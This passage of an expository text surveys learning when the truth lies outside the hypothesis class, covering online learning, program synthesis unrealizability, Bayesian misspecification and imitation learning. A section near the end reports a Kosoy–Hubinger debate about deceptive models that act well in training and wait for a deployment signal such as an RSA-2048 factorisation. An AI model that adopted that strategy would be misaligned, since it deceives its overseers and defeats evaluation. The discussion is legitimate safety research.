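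Adding classes can make the best-in-class error as small as we like without making it zero. Suppose the target's cut-off is √½, or 0.70710678…, whose decimals never end. If a million inputs are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the cut-off 0.707 misclassifies about 107 of them, and 0.707107 probably misclassifies none. But some inputs always lie between a finite decimal and √½, so each of these hypotheses will keep making mistakes if the random inputs never end. Adding all real cut-offs to the class would include the target, but Lu cites a proof that no learner is then certain to make only finitely many mistakes for every cut-off, even on evenly distributed random inputs.

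For some classes, no program can run the Standard Optimal Algorithm. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) studies which classes a program can learn with finitely many mistakes. It cites earlier proofs that a program can achieve a fixed mistake bound whenever the class has finite Littlestone dimension and another program can list its hypotheses.

### Wrong corrections and missing hypotheses

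The labels a learner receives can disagree with the best hypothesis because the target is outside the class, or because the target is inside it and some of the corrections are wrong. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "agnostic" can refer to either case. Because neural networks can express so much, the paper assumes that one of them produces the correct labels and that an adversary alters some of those labels. The more common reading is that the labels are correct and no hypothesis matches all of them.

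Compare two situations on the numbers 1 to 16, with all inputs equally common:

- The target is the interval from 5 to 12, and every correction is accurate. The best threshold, 5, disagrees with a quarter of the labels.
- The target is threshold 5 itself, but each correction has an independent 25% chance of being wrong. Threshold 5 again disagrees with a quarter of the labels.

In the first situation, a learner restricted to thresholds is wrong at least a quarter of the time, however long it runs. In the second, the 2009 bound by Ben-David and colleagues limits the learner's expected mistakes, counted against the true labels, to ln 17 / 0.134, or about 21 in total. About 2,500 of the corrections it receives over 10,000 rounds are wrong, so its predictions become far more reliable than the corrections.

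Independent errors average out. At this noise level, the learner multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 1/√3, or about 0.58, whenever the hypothesis disagrees with the label received. Take an input on which some other threshold disagrees with the target. With probability ¾ the label is correct and that threshold's weight falls relative to the target's by a factor of 0.58. With probability ¼ the label is wrong and the ratio rises by a factor of 1.73. On average the ratio is multiplied by

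$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}+\tfrac14\cdot\sqrt3\approx 0.866,$$

so it shrinks by about 13% each time such an input appears. This is the 0.134 in the bound. When the target is an interval, the labels on 13 to 16 count against threshold 5 every time, and no amount of averaging changes that.

If the target is in the class and each correction is wrong with probability at most γ, every true mistake adds at least 1 − 2γ to the expected regret. With γ = ¼, the expected number of true mistakes is at most twice the expected regret. Regret gives no such bound when the target is outside the class, where the learner with a regret of two made 20,001 mistakes.

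Storing corrections is a poor strategy when they may be wrong. A learner that repeats the latest label it received for each input would be wrong in a quarter of all later rounds. It could take a majority vote over all the labels received for that input, but each input would have to come back many times. *Robust Online Classification* (2023) studies a much wider range of noise and also counts mistakes against the true labels.

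A developer who receives a report that contradicts the model's best rule may not know whether the report is mistaken or the rule has an exception. Having several independent reviewers label the same input would help distinguish the two, since random errors produce conflicting labels while a real exception produces the same label each time. If every input occurs only once and has only one label, the labels alone may not be enough to tell. The coin tosses in the block example define a fixed target, but they look exactly like noise.

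## Program synthesis when no allowed program meets the specification

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a formal specification. The specification defines which outputs are correct, so the corrections are never wrong, and a checker can examine a candidate program on all inputs at once. In *syntax-guided synthesis*, the user also supplies a grammar that determines which programs the synthesizer may return. These programs are the hypothesis class, and the specification takes the place of the target, although several programs may meet it. The problem is *unrealizable* if no allowed program meets the specification.

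### The counterexample loop

Many synthesizers use *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, which repeats these steps:

1. The synthesizer proposes an allowed program that is correct on every stored input. If there is none, the loop reports that the problem is unrealizable.
2. The checker looks for an input on which the program violates the specification. If there is none, the loop returns the program.
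3. Otherwise, the loop stores that input as a counterexample and goes back to step 1.

The checker acts as the teacher in Angluin's model, so a program that passes is certain to be correct. The loop also keeps every counterexample, so a repair can't bring back an earlier failure, as repairs did for the learner that alternated between thresholds 12 and 14.

Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, apply the loop to the maximum of x and y. The output must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. This is easy if the grammar allows "if x > y then x else y". Without if-then-else, their grammar produces only sums of x, y, 0 and 1, which all have the form ax + by + c. Starting from the input (0, 1), the loop can go as follows:

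| Round | Program proposed | Counterexample | Program's output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | None fits | | | |

The input (0, 0) requires c = 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) then require a = 1 and b = 1. The only remaining program is x + y, which is wrong on (1, 1), so these four inputs rule out all of the infinitely many allowed programs.

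The loop never needs more than four inputs here, whichever ones the checker returns, even if a, b and c can be any real numbers. Each stored input gives a linear equation in a, b and c. The current program satisfies the earlier equations but not the new one, so the new one either contradicts them or removes a degree of freedom. After three inputs at most one program is left, and the next counterexample refutes it. Three well-chosen inputs can be enough, such as (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1). The output of ax + by + c on (1, 1) is the average of its outputs on the other two, and that average would have to be 2.

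### When the loop never stops

*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the loop runs forever. The specification is f(x) > x, and the allowed programs are the positive constants. A constant greater than every stored input satisfies the specification on those inputs, so step 1 always succeeds. But every constant c fails on x = c, so the checker never accepts one.

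An unrealizable problem can therefore end in a report of failure or not end at all:

| Specification | Allowed programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) > x | Constants from 1 to 1,000 | The loop uses up the finite class and reports failure after at most 1,000 counterexamples |
| Maximum of x and y | ax + by + c | At most four inputs refute the infinite class |
| f(x) > x | All positive constants | Some program fits every finite set of inputs, so the loop runs forever |

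In the finite case, the number of rounds depends on the checker. If the synthesizer always proposes the smallest constant that fits and the checker returns the smallest counterexample, the loop takes all 1,000 rounds. If the checker returns x = 1,000 in the first round, that input rules out every constant.

The loop can also keep running when programs store corrections. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (Nagy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) considers the task of setting x to the value of y when the program may only compare y with constants and assign constants to x. One such program sets x to 5 when y is 5, to 3 when y is 3, and to 2 otherwise. A longer program can handle any finite list of inputs correctly, much as a large neural network can fit any finite set of corrections. But each program can produce only finitely many values of x, so it fails on all other values of y.

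With an infinite class, the loop may run forever even if a correct program exists. Suppose the grammar for f(x) > x allows x + 1 as well as constants. A synthesizer that prefers constants will always find one that fits the counterexamples so far, so it will never propose x + 1. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, note that termination is easy to guarantee for finite classes but not for infinite ones. They also prove that using a checker that returns the smallest counterexample, rather than an arbitrary one, doesn't increase the set of classes on which the loop can succeed.

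The remedy is to try programs in order of length. If a correct program exists, only finitely many programs come before the first correct one, and each counterexample eliminates at least one of them, so the loop must reach a correct program. If the loop runs forever, the problem is unrealizable. But while it is running, an observer cannot tell whether it will run forever or stop at the next program.

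### Proving that no program works

The synthesizer can report failure in step 1 only if it can determine that no allowed program fits the stored inputs. Testing programs one by one can't establish this when there are infinitely many. The 2019 paper introduced a tool called NOPE, which translates the grammar into a program that builds an expression by making arbitrary choices and evaluates it on all the stored inputs. A standard program analyzer then tries to prove that no sequence of choices produces an expression that is correct on every stored input. For the maximum example, this took half a second.

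Hu, Breck and colleagues tested NOPE on 132 variants of competition problems, with grammars that lacked something the solution needed, such as one more if-then-else. NOPE proved 59 of them unrealizable, using one to nine inputs for each. Existing synthesizers timed out on all 59. Proofs of unrealizability can also show that a program is as simple as possible. For example, since no program without if-then-else computes the maximum, a solution with one if-then-else uses the fewest possible.

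The 2020 paper's tool, NAY, calculates the set of outputs that programs in the grammar can produce on the stored inputs. Suppose the target is 2x + 2 and the allowed programs are 0, 3x, 6x and so on. For x = 1, every possible output is a multiple of 3, but the correct output is 4, so no allowed program is correct. Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues proved that, for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, with or without if-then-else, this method always determines whether any allowed program is correct on a given finite set of inputs. NAY proved 70 of the same 132 problems unrealizable.

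Neither tool can prove that the constants fail on f(x) > x, because no finite set of inputs rules them all out. A proof has to use a different input for each program. *Unrealizability Logic* (Kim, D'Antoni and Reps, 2022) presents a formal system for such proofs, based on induction over the grammar. In one example, some programs repeatedly add 2 to x and others repeatedly add 3, but none do both. The task is to get from a multiple of 6 to a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6. Adding 2 once keeps an even number even, and if two programs each keep it even, so does running one after the other. By induction, all programs that add 2 produce even numbers. In the same way, all programs that add 3 produce multiples of 3. A number that leaves remainder 1 is neither even nor a multiple of 3, so no program works.

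Nagy and colleagues automated much of this reasoning in a tool called Wuldo. For the programs that should set x to y, the key fact is that each program's outputs have an upper bound. A single assignment has such a bound, and a program that has one still does after adding an if-then-else with one more constant. So every program fails when y exceeds its bound. Wuldo can complete such proofs when the user supplies the key fact, and sometimes finds the fact itself.

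Nagy and colleagues also found that the original logic could not prove every true statement about programs with loops, contrary to its inventors' claim. *Semantics of Sets of Programs* (Kim, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty using loops that add 1 to x as long as x is less than E, where E can be any even number. If x starts at 0, every such loop ends with x even. But an analysis that tracks only which outputs the set of programs can produce, and not which program produces each output, can't rule out that E is 2 in the first test and 0 in the second. The loop would then stop with x at 1, an odd number. The analysis must instead follow each program over any number of inputs at once. The paper gives a logic that does this and can prove every true statement of this kind, provided it can express and prove the necessary facts about the data.

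### What no algorithm can decide

No algorithm can decide for every synthesis problem whether a solution exists. *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) proves this for several logics common in synthesis, including one for arrays and one for bit strings that programs can join into longer ones. If the data can take only a fixed, finite set of values, the question is decidable for the usual kind of grammar, because the programs then compute only finitely many different functions.

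For a general-purpose programming language, deciding whether any program meets a specification is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. A solution exists if *there is* a program such that *for every* input *there is* a number of steps after which it stops with a correct output. *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete* (Kim, 2024) shows that in general none of these three quantifiers can be removed. Even with a perfect checker, which settles the last two for any given program, a synthesizer can confirm that a solution exists only by finding one. If the specification covers only finitely many inputs, the problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

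Practical synthesizers therefore combine a search for programs with incomplete tests for unrealizability. PolySemist, described in *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (2025), fills in gaps in a partly written communication protocol. It recognized 80 of 123 unrealizable problems and timed out after an hour on the others, while an earlier tool recognized 16. Some of these problems were unrealizable because the grammar for the gaps was too limited, and others because the fixed parts of the protocol ruled out any solution. Proph, a tool for recursive programs described in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026), recognized 54 of 60 unrealizable problems and timed out on the other six.

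Like Littlestone's mistake bound, some program synthesis guarantees apply only to realizable problems. The method in *Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* (2026), for example, is guaranteed to find a program if one exists.

The synthesizer can also be a language model. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses one to look for regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. Counterexamples from a checker substantially improved the model's results, especially when they came in clusters. But a language model may miss a program that fits, so its failure in step 1 doesn't prove that no such program exists.

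### Settling for the best available program

A user may prefer an imperfect program to none. *Inductive Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data* (Handa and Rinard, 2020) describes a synthesizer that finds the best approximation when no allowed program is exactly right. The user must also supply a loss function that measures how serious the errors are, a measure of program complexity, and a rule for trading loss against complexity.

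The choice of loss function can change which program is best. When the target is the maximum of x and y on the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), four programs of the form ax + by + c are wrong on only one input: x, y, x + y and the constant 1. These are the best programs if the loss is the number of wrong outputs. If the loss is the sum of squared errors, the best program is x/2 + y/2 + 1/4, which is off by 1/4 on every input.

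The user must also decide which inputs count. If x and y range from 0 to 9, the programs x and y are each right on 55 of the 100 pairs, x + y on 19, and the constant 1 on three.

Handa and Rinard's method can also clean data by treating the examples that the best program gets wrong as corrupted. This can help when the errors are in the data, but here every example is correct. If the synthesizer chose x + y, it would mark the correct answer for (1, 1) as an error and might delete the evidence that the grammar is too weak.

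Some specifications have inputs with no correct output, so enlarging the grammar cannot help. Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic*, give the example of finding a y for which x² + y² lies between 0.9 and 1. No such y exists when x is 2, so standard tools return no program, even if the user never intended to enter 2. The user could restrict the specification to values of x between −1 and 1, but such restrictions are often hard to work out. The paper's tool is meant to produce a program that returns a correct y when there is one and otherwise reports that there is none. When a specification has several output variables, the program may wrongly report that no answer exists, but any answer it gives is correct.

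Best-effort synthesis for agents that act in an uncertain environment needs no loss function. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel through a door that someone may have locked. No strategy guarantees delivery, so the problem is unrealizable in classical synthesis. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy succeeds in all the same circumstances and in some further ones. Staying put is not best-effort, because trying the door sometimes works. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) explains that a best-effort strategy always exists. If some strategy guarantees success, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that do, as *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes. The user specifies only the goal and what the environment may do, so if there are two doors and time to try only one, trying either can be best-effort, even if one of them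 is almost always locked.

### Reporting failure or carrying on

A regret-minimizing learner also falls back on the best available program, but it doesn't report that none is right. Suppose exponential weights chooses among x, y, x + y and 1, and the four inputs from the maximum example come up equally often over a million rounds. The best program makes 250,000 mistakes, and the learner makes at most about 250,833 on average. The learner meets its guarantee, but its predictions don't show that every program in its class is wrong. The counterexample loop would have reported that after four inputs but left the user without a program.

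A developer could get both by running the learner and separately recording which programs have made a mistake. Once all four have, the developer knows the class has to change, just as when a version space becomes empty. If the class is the positive constants and the specification is f(x) > x, this check would never reveal the problem, because some constant is always right on every input so far.

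## Bayesian prediction when the prior leaves out the truth

A Bayesian predictor starts with a *prior*, a set of weights on its hypotheses that add up to one. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every possible next observation, and the predictor's own probability is the weighted average of these. After the observation, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one again. The new weights are the *posterior*. (This is exponential weights with a learning rate of 1 and a different measure of error.)

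The measure of error is *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability p to what happened has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of one half, 6.6 bits for a probability of 1%, and zero for certainty in the right outcome.

### What positive weight on the truth guarantees

Multiplying the predictor's successive probabilities gives its probability P for the whole sequence of observations. This equals the weighted average of the probabilities P_h that the hypotheses give to the same sequence, so it is at least as large as any single term in that average:

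$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \ge w(h)\,P_h(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

where w(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P} \le \log_2\frac{1}{P_h} + \log_2\frac{1}{w(h)}.$$

The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/w(h)). If h has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the excess is less than ten bits, however long the sequence.

The derivation assumes nothing about where the data come from. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point this out in *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they compare hypotheses to experts that the predictor trusts to different degrees. They add that without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of something as simple as an average may be arbitrarily bad.

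If the true hypothesis has positive weight, the same bound also limits how often the predictor can be far off. No forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities, so the predictor's expected excess loss is never negative in any round. If the predictor gives the truth a weight of 1/1,000, these excesses add up to less than ten bits over infinitely many rounds, so they must shrink toward zero. With two possible outcomes, a probability that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.029 bits of expected loss. The predictor can therefore be that far off in at most about 345 rounds on average.

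If the truth is also deterministic, its log loss is zero, while each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the predictor's. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the predictor therefore makes at most nine mistakes, the same limit as for halving.

When the prior leaves out the truth, the predictor can do better than every hypothesis in some rounds, and these gains can offset bad predictions in others.

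### A coin whose runs double in length

Suppose a predictor assumes that the tosses of a coin are independent and have a fixed but unknown bias, and treats all biases as equally likely at the start. After H heads in N tosses, its probability that the next toss is heads follows Laplace's *rule of succession*:

$$\frac{H+1}{N+2}.$$

If the tosses simply alternate between heads and tails, no bias describes them, but the rule settles at one half, which is the best that a fixed bias can do. It fares much worse if the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on:

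| Run | Tosses in the run | Heads so far | Tails so far | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 head | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 2 tails | 1 | 2 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 0.353 |
| 5 | 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 0.338 |

At the end of each run, the predictor assigns a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that does not occur in the next run. The counts of heads and tails become equal about a third of the way through that run, and by its end the proportions have reversed. The predicted probability of heads therefore keeps moving between one third and two thirds.

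The posterior still becomes more and more concentrated. After 20 runs, or 1,048,575 tosses, more than 95% of its weight is on biases within 0.001 of one third. One run later, more than 95% is on biases within 0.001 of two thirds.

The predictor still does almost as well as the best constant probability chosen in hindsight. After 20 runs, the best constant is a one-third probability of heads, with a total log loss of about 962,900 bits. Laplace's rule has lost only about ten bits more. Its excess after N tosses can never be above log₂(N + 1), because it gives each possible number of heads from 0 to N the same probability, 1/(N + 1), while no constant can give any of them a probability above 1. (The bound grows with N because the prior spreads its weight over infinitely many biases, so no single one has positive weight.)

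A constant prediction chosen before the first toss can do much worse. If it gives heads a probability of one-third, its average loss is 0.92 bits per toss by the end of a long run of tails and rises to 1.25 bits by the end of the following run of heads.

If the predictor had to name the likelier outcome before each toss, it would be wrong about 350,000 times in the first 20 runs, about as often as the best constant guess, "always tails". The rule "same as the last toss" would be wrong at most once per run, or 20 times in all, but it isn't in the class.

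### Where the posterior concentrates

The doubling runs are a hard case because the proportion of heads never settles. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior usually behaves better. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true distribution. The conditions limit the complexity of the class and require the prior to put enough weight near the best hypothesis.

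Several hypotheses may be equally close to the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that can contain more than one point, and need not converge to any fixed distribution over it. If the model is correct, the set contains only the true value.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the second hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is ordinary, and it puts the odds at 4¹⁰⁰ to one for the hypothesis it favors. The lead returns to zero again and again, so the posterior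 keeps switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

### A regression with half its points at zero

Even when one hypothesis is clearly the best, the posterior may take a long time to concentrate on it. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, each hypothesis modeled the output as a weighted sum of up to 50 inputs plus random noise of constant variance. The prior favored sums with few inputs.

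The data violated only the assumption about noise. For each point, a coin toss decided whether the inputs and the output were all exactly zero. Otherwise the inputs were random, and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The hypothesis in the class with the smallest divergence from the truth had exactly the right weights.

Until about 100 data points, the Bayesian predictor's expected squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The posterior favored sums with far too many inputs, which fitted the noise. The predictor eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. When the noise really was constant, the same method did very well with either number.

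The predictor's log loss was excellent throughout. An average of many hypotheses can differ greatly from each of them, and here the average had very little spread at the zero points, where the output was always exactly zero. The low log loss at those points more than made up for bad predictions elsewhere. After about 90 points, the predictor was so far ahead of the best single hypothesis that, if the data had come from the prior, the chance of such a lead would have been below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A suspiciously low log loss can be a sign that the truth is outside the class.

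Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly. Before updating the weights, their method takes the probability each hypothesis assigned to the observation and raises it to a power η below 1, chosen from the data. With η = ½, a hypothesis that assigned the observation a probability of ¼ has its weight halved instead of quartered. The method did far better than standard Bayes on the data with zero points and only slightly worse when the model was correct.

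The experiment was designed to cause problems, and the effect can be much smaller on real data. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) compared standard Bayes with the slower method in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*. For daily maximum temperatures in Seattle, the slower method reduced the mean squared error from 6.16 to 6.04, or about 2%. For nitrogen dioxide in London, it reduced the error from 1,201 to 1,142, or about 5%.

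In some infinite classes, the posterior never settles on the best classifier. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a class with one good classifier, which is wrong on 20% of inputs, and infinitely many bad ones, each wrong on almost 36%. The bad classifiers make mistakes only on certain hard examples, independently of one another. However much data arrives, some bad classifier will have been right every time by luck, and its posterior weight will far exceed that of the good one. It will eventually make mistakes, but by then another bad classifier will have a perfect record. If the prior weights fall slowly enough along the list of classifiers, the Bayesian predictor's error rate stays near 36% forever.

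The guarantee on log loss doesn't rule this out. The good classifier's log loss is about 0.72 bits per example, and the Bayesian predictor's log loss is at least one bit on every mistake, so the guarantee only limits its long-run error rate to about 72%. A simpler method, which picks a single classifier by balancing its errors on the data against its prior weight, does converge to the best error rate.

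### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an AI agent cannot fix a wrong model by trying a larger one, as a statistician might, because the agent is part of the world it has to predict. An exact model of that world would include an exact model of the agent, which would include the model itself. The agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else.

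This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes and can refer to itself without an infinite regress. A *quine*, for example, is a program that prints its own source code. An agent could similarly store a compressed description of the rest of the world, with a gap where the description itself belongs and an instruction for filling it.

Compression works only if the world is regular enough. There are more long files than short ones, so an agent that makes up less than half of its world cannot have a separate description for every possible state of the rest. It might still have one for each likely state.

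A Bayesian predictor must also be able to compute what its hypotheses predict, because it updates each hypothesis's weight using the probability that the hypothesis gave to each observation. If computing that probability would take longer than the predictor has, the true hypothesis is of little use even if the prior contains it. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but be able to work out the consequences only roughly.

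*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalizes this limitation by modeling the agent as a small machine simulated inside a universal computer. It proves that such an agent is always constrained, whatever its capacity. The agent's situation is equivalent to being in a partly hidden environment with infinitely many possible states, where a good agent keeps adapting instead of converging to a fixed solution.

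Making the agent larger would not help if the world reacts to its predictions, as drivers do when a navigation program predicts that a road will be clear. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, road builders look at a map of the planned route and deliberately build something else.

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, avoids some of these problems by using every program as a hypothesis. Its prior gives a 1,000-bit program a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its total log loss exceeds that program's by at most about 1,000 bits, even if no program describes the world. That bound covers only its predictions, and the known results on how well AIXI acts assume that the true environment is in its class. AIXI is not computable, so its class doesn't include a world that contains another AIXI.

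### The grain of truth problem

When learning agents play a game, each must learn the others' strategies. An agent's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the strategies the other agents actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all agents have such priors and respond optimally to their beliefs, play in an infinitely repeated game approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. It is difficult to find a class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

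*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, can put the best responses outside the class.

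Their general solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about randomized programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A question names a program and a number p:

- If the program outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, and the program always outputs something, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

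The last rule avoids contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the rule allows the random answer.

Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that programs with access to this oracle can compute. Such a program can compute a Bayesian mixture over the class, so the mixture also belongs to the class. Such a program can also act optimally by querying the oracle for which of two actions has the higher expected reward. If the two are equal, a random answer does no harm. Each agent's prior can therefore give positive weight to a world that contains other agents like it.

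No ordinary program can compute the oracle exactly, but one can produce guesses that converge to its answers, although it can never determine how close they are. The solution also assumes that the agents have unlimited computing time. It includes the truth in the class by making both the class and the agents far more powerful than any real system.

A grain of truth does not ensure good play if the agents don't know the rules of the game. In *matching pennies*, the first player wins when both choose the same side of a coin, and the second wins when they differ. Leike and colleagues describe priors under which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Both could do better, but under each player's prior, any departure from the routine is likely to lead to zero reward forever, so neither experiments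 and learns otherwise.

*Thompson sampling* solves this. An agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. Such agents explore enough to approach an equilibrium in every computable game, even an unknown one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behavior.

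### Infra-Bayesianism

In *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges a plan by its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set.

A hypothesis that is a set of distributions can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose every even-numbered toss of a coin is heads and the other tosses follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give probabilities for all the tosses, but a set can contain every distribution in which the even-numbered tosses are heads. An agent with this hypothesis can bet on heads in the even rounds, decline to bet in the others, and be certain to win whatever the pattern is.

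Considering the worst case also protects the agent against a better predictor. Suppose there are two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The agent may decline to answer. If it answers, it wins $1.10 when right and loses $1 when wrong.

A Bayesian agent that treats Omega's choice as unrelated to its own answers expects to gain five cents, so it accepts. But it has only a one-in-four chance of having the right answer ready for both questions. In all other cases, Omega can ask one that the agent will get wrong. The agent's expected result is

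$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475,$$

a loss of 47.5 cents per round.

An infra-Bayesian agent can use the set of all distributions in which the answers are fair coin tosses and Omega chooses the question in any way. Every plan that involves betting has a negative expected payoff under some distribution in this set. Declining always gives zero, so the agent declines. If Omega chose the question by tossing a coin, the agent would be giving up five cents per round by declining.

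An agent can also have a prior over many sets of environments and learn which sets fit. The aim is to guarantee that if some set contains the true environment, the agent will eventually do about as well as that set's worst member allows. Assuming that some set contains the true environment is weaker than assuming ordinary realizability, since the agent need not be able to describe that environment exactly. The assumption can still be false, and a set broad enough to be sure of containing the truth may guarantee very little.

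Infra-Bayesianism is still a mathematical theory. It has produced regret bounds for fairly simple decision problems, but not yet a practical way to train large AI systems.

### When a harmful hypothesis also fits

Including the truth in the class may not be enough if another hypothesis makes the same predictions on all the data so far. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,000, and a harmful one has a weight of 1/100 and makes the same predictions throughout training. Bayesian updating multiplies both weights by the same factors, so the harmful hypothesis keeps ten times the weight of the true one. When their predictions finally differ, the predictor follows the harmful one. If these are the only two hypotheses left, the log loss from this error is about 3.5 bits, well within the ten-bit bound, and the next update removes the harmful hypothesis. The bound limits the number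 of such errors but not how much damage a single error does.

Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, debated this in 2021 in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a learner that imitates a demonstrator. Kosoy had suggested training a model entirely on artificial environments drawn from a prior that favors simple ones. The model would learn to abstain when plausible hypotheses disagreed. Under realizability, Kosoy argued, the real world would be one more draw from the same prior, so nothing would distinguish deployment from training, and a model could not behave well only in training. A model that almost never failed in training would therefore be very unlikely to fail in deployment. With n training environments, each run for as long as the deployment, the probability of failure would fall in proportion to 1/n.

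Hubinger replied that realizability "basically doesn't help" if a deceptive model is easier for training to find than a correct one. The correct model would be in the class, but training would stop at the deceptive one. Hubinger also doubted that developers could keep a useful system from knowing whether it was in training. For example, text from the internet would reveal the date, or whether anyone had factored RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge. A deceptive model could wait for such a sign, and developers who didn't know the factors could not test how it would respond to them.

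Kosoy answered that this was an objection to the assumption of realizability, because a real world full of such clues is not a draw from the training prior. The two had been using "realizability" differently. Hubinger had taken it to mean that the true model has some positive prior probability, in which case a deceptive model could still be more probable. Kosoy meant that, in a Bayesian setting, the bounds depend on how large that probability is, so one can treat the true environment as a draw from the prior. Hubinger accepted that under this definition the problem was the assumption itself, but seriously questioned whether the assumption could apply in practice.

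## Imitating an expert that the model cannot represent

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert, such as a human driver or a writer. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The hypothesis class is the set of policies that training can produce, and the target is the expert's policy. The target is often outside the class, because the expert sees things the program can't or is a much larger model.

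In imitation learning, the learner's answers also affect which inputs it gets next. A program that steers slightly too far left soon reaches a part of the road where the expert never drives.

### Corrections on the learner's own path

The simplest method is *behavior cloning*, in which the developer records the expert and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how the policy's mistakes can compound. If the policy errs in one of every 10,000 situations on the expert's path, it has about a 10% chance of leaving that path in a 1,000-step run. If it then never returns and errs at every later step, it makes about 48 mistakes per run on average, compared with 0.1 if its mistakes did not take it off the path. In general, an error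 rate of ε on the expert's path can lead to as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps.

Their algorithm, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects corrections in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy performs the task. In some versions, the expert takes over now and then.
3. The expert labels every situation that came up with the right action.
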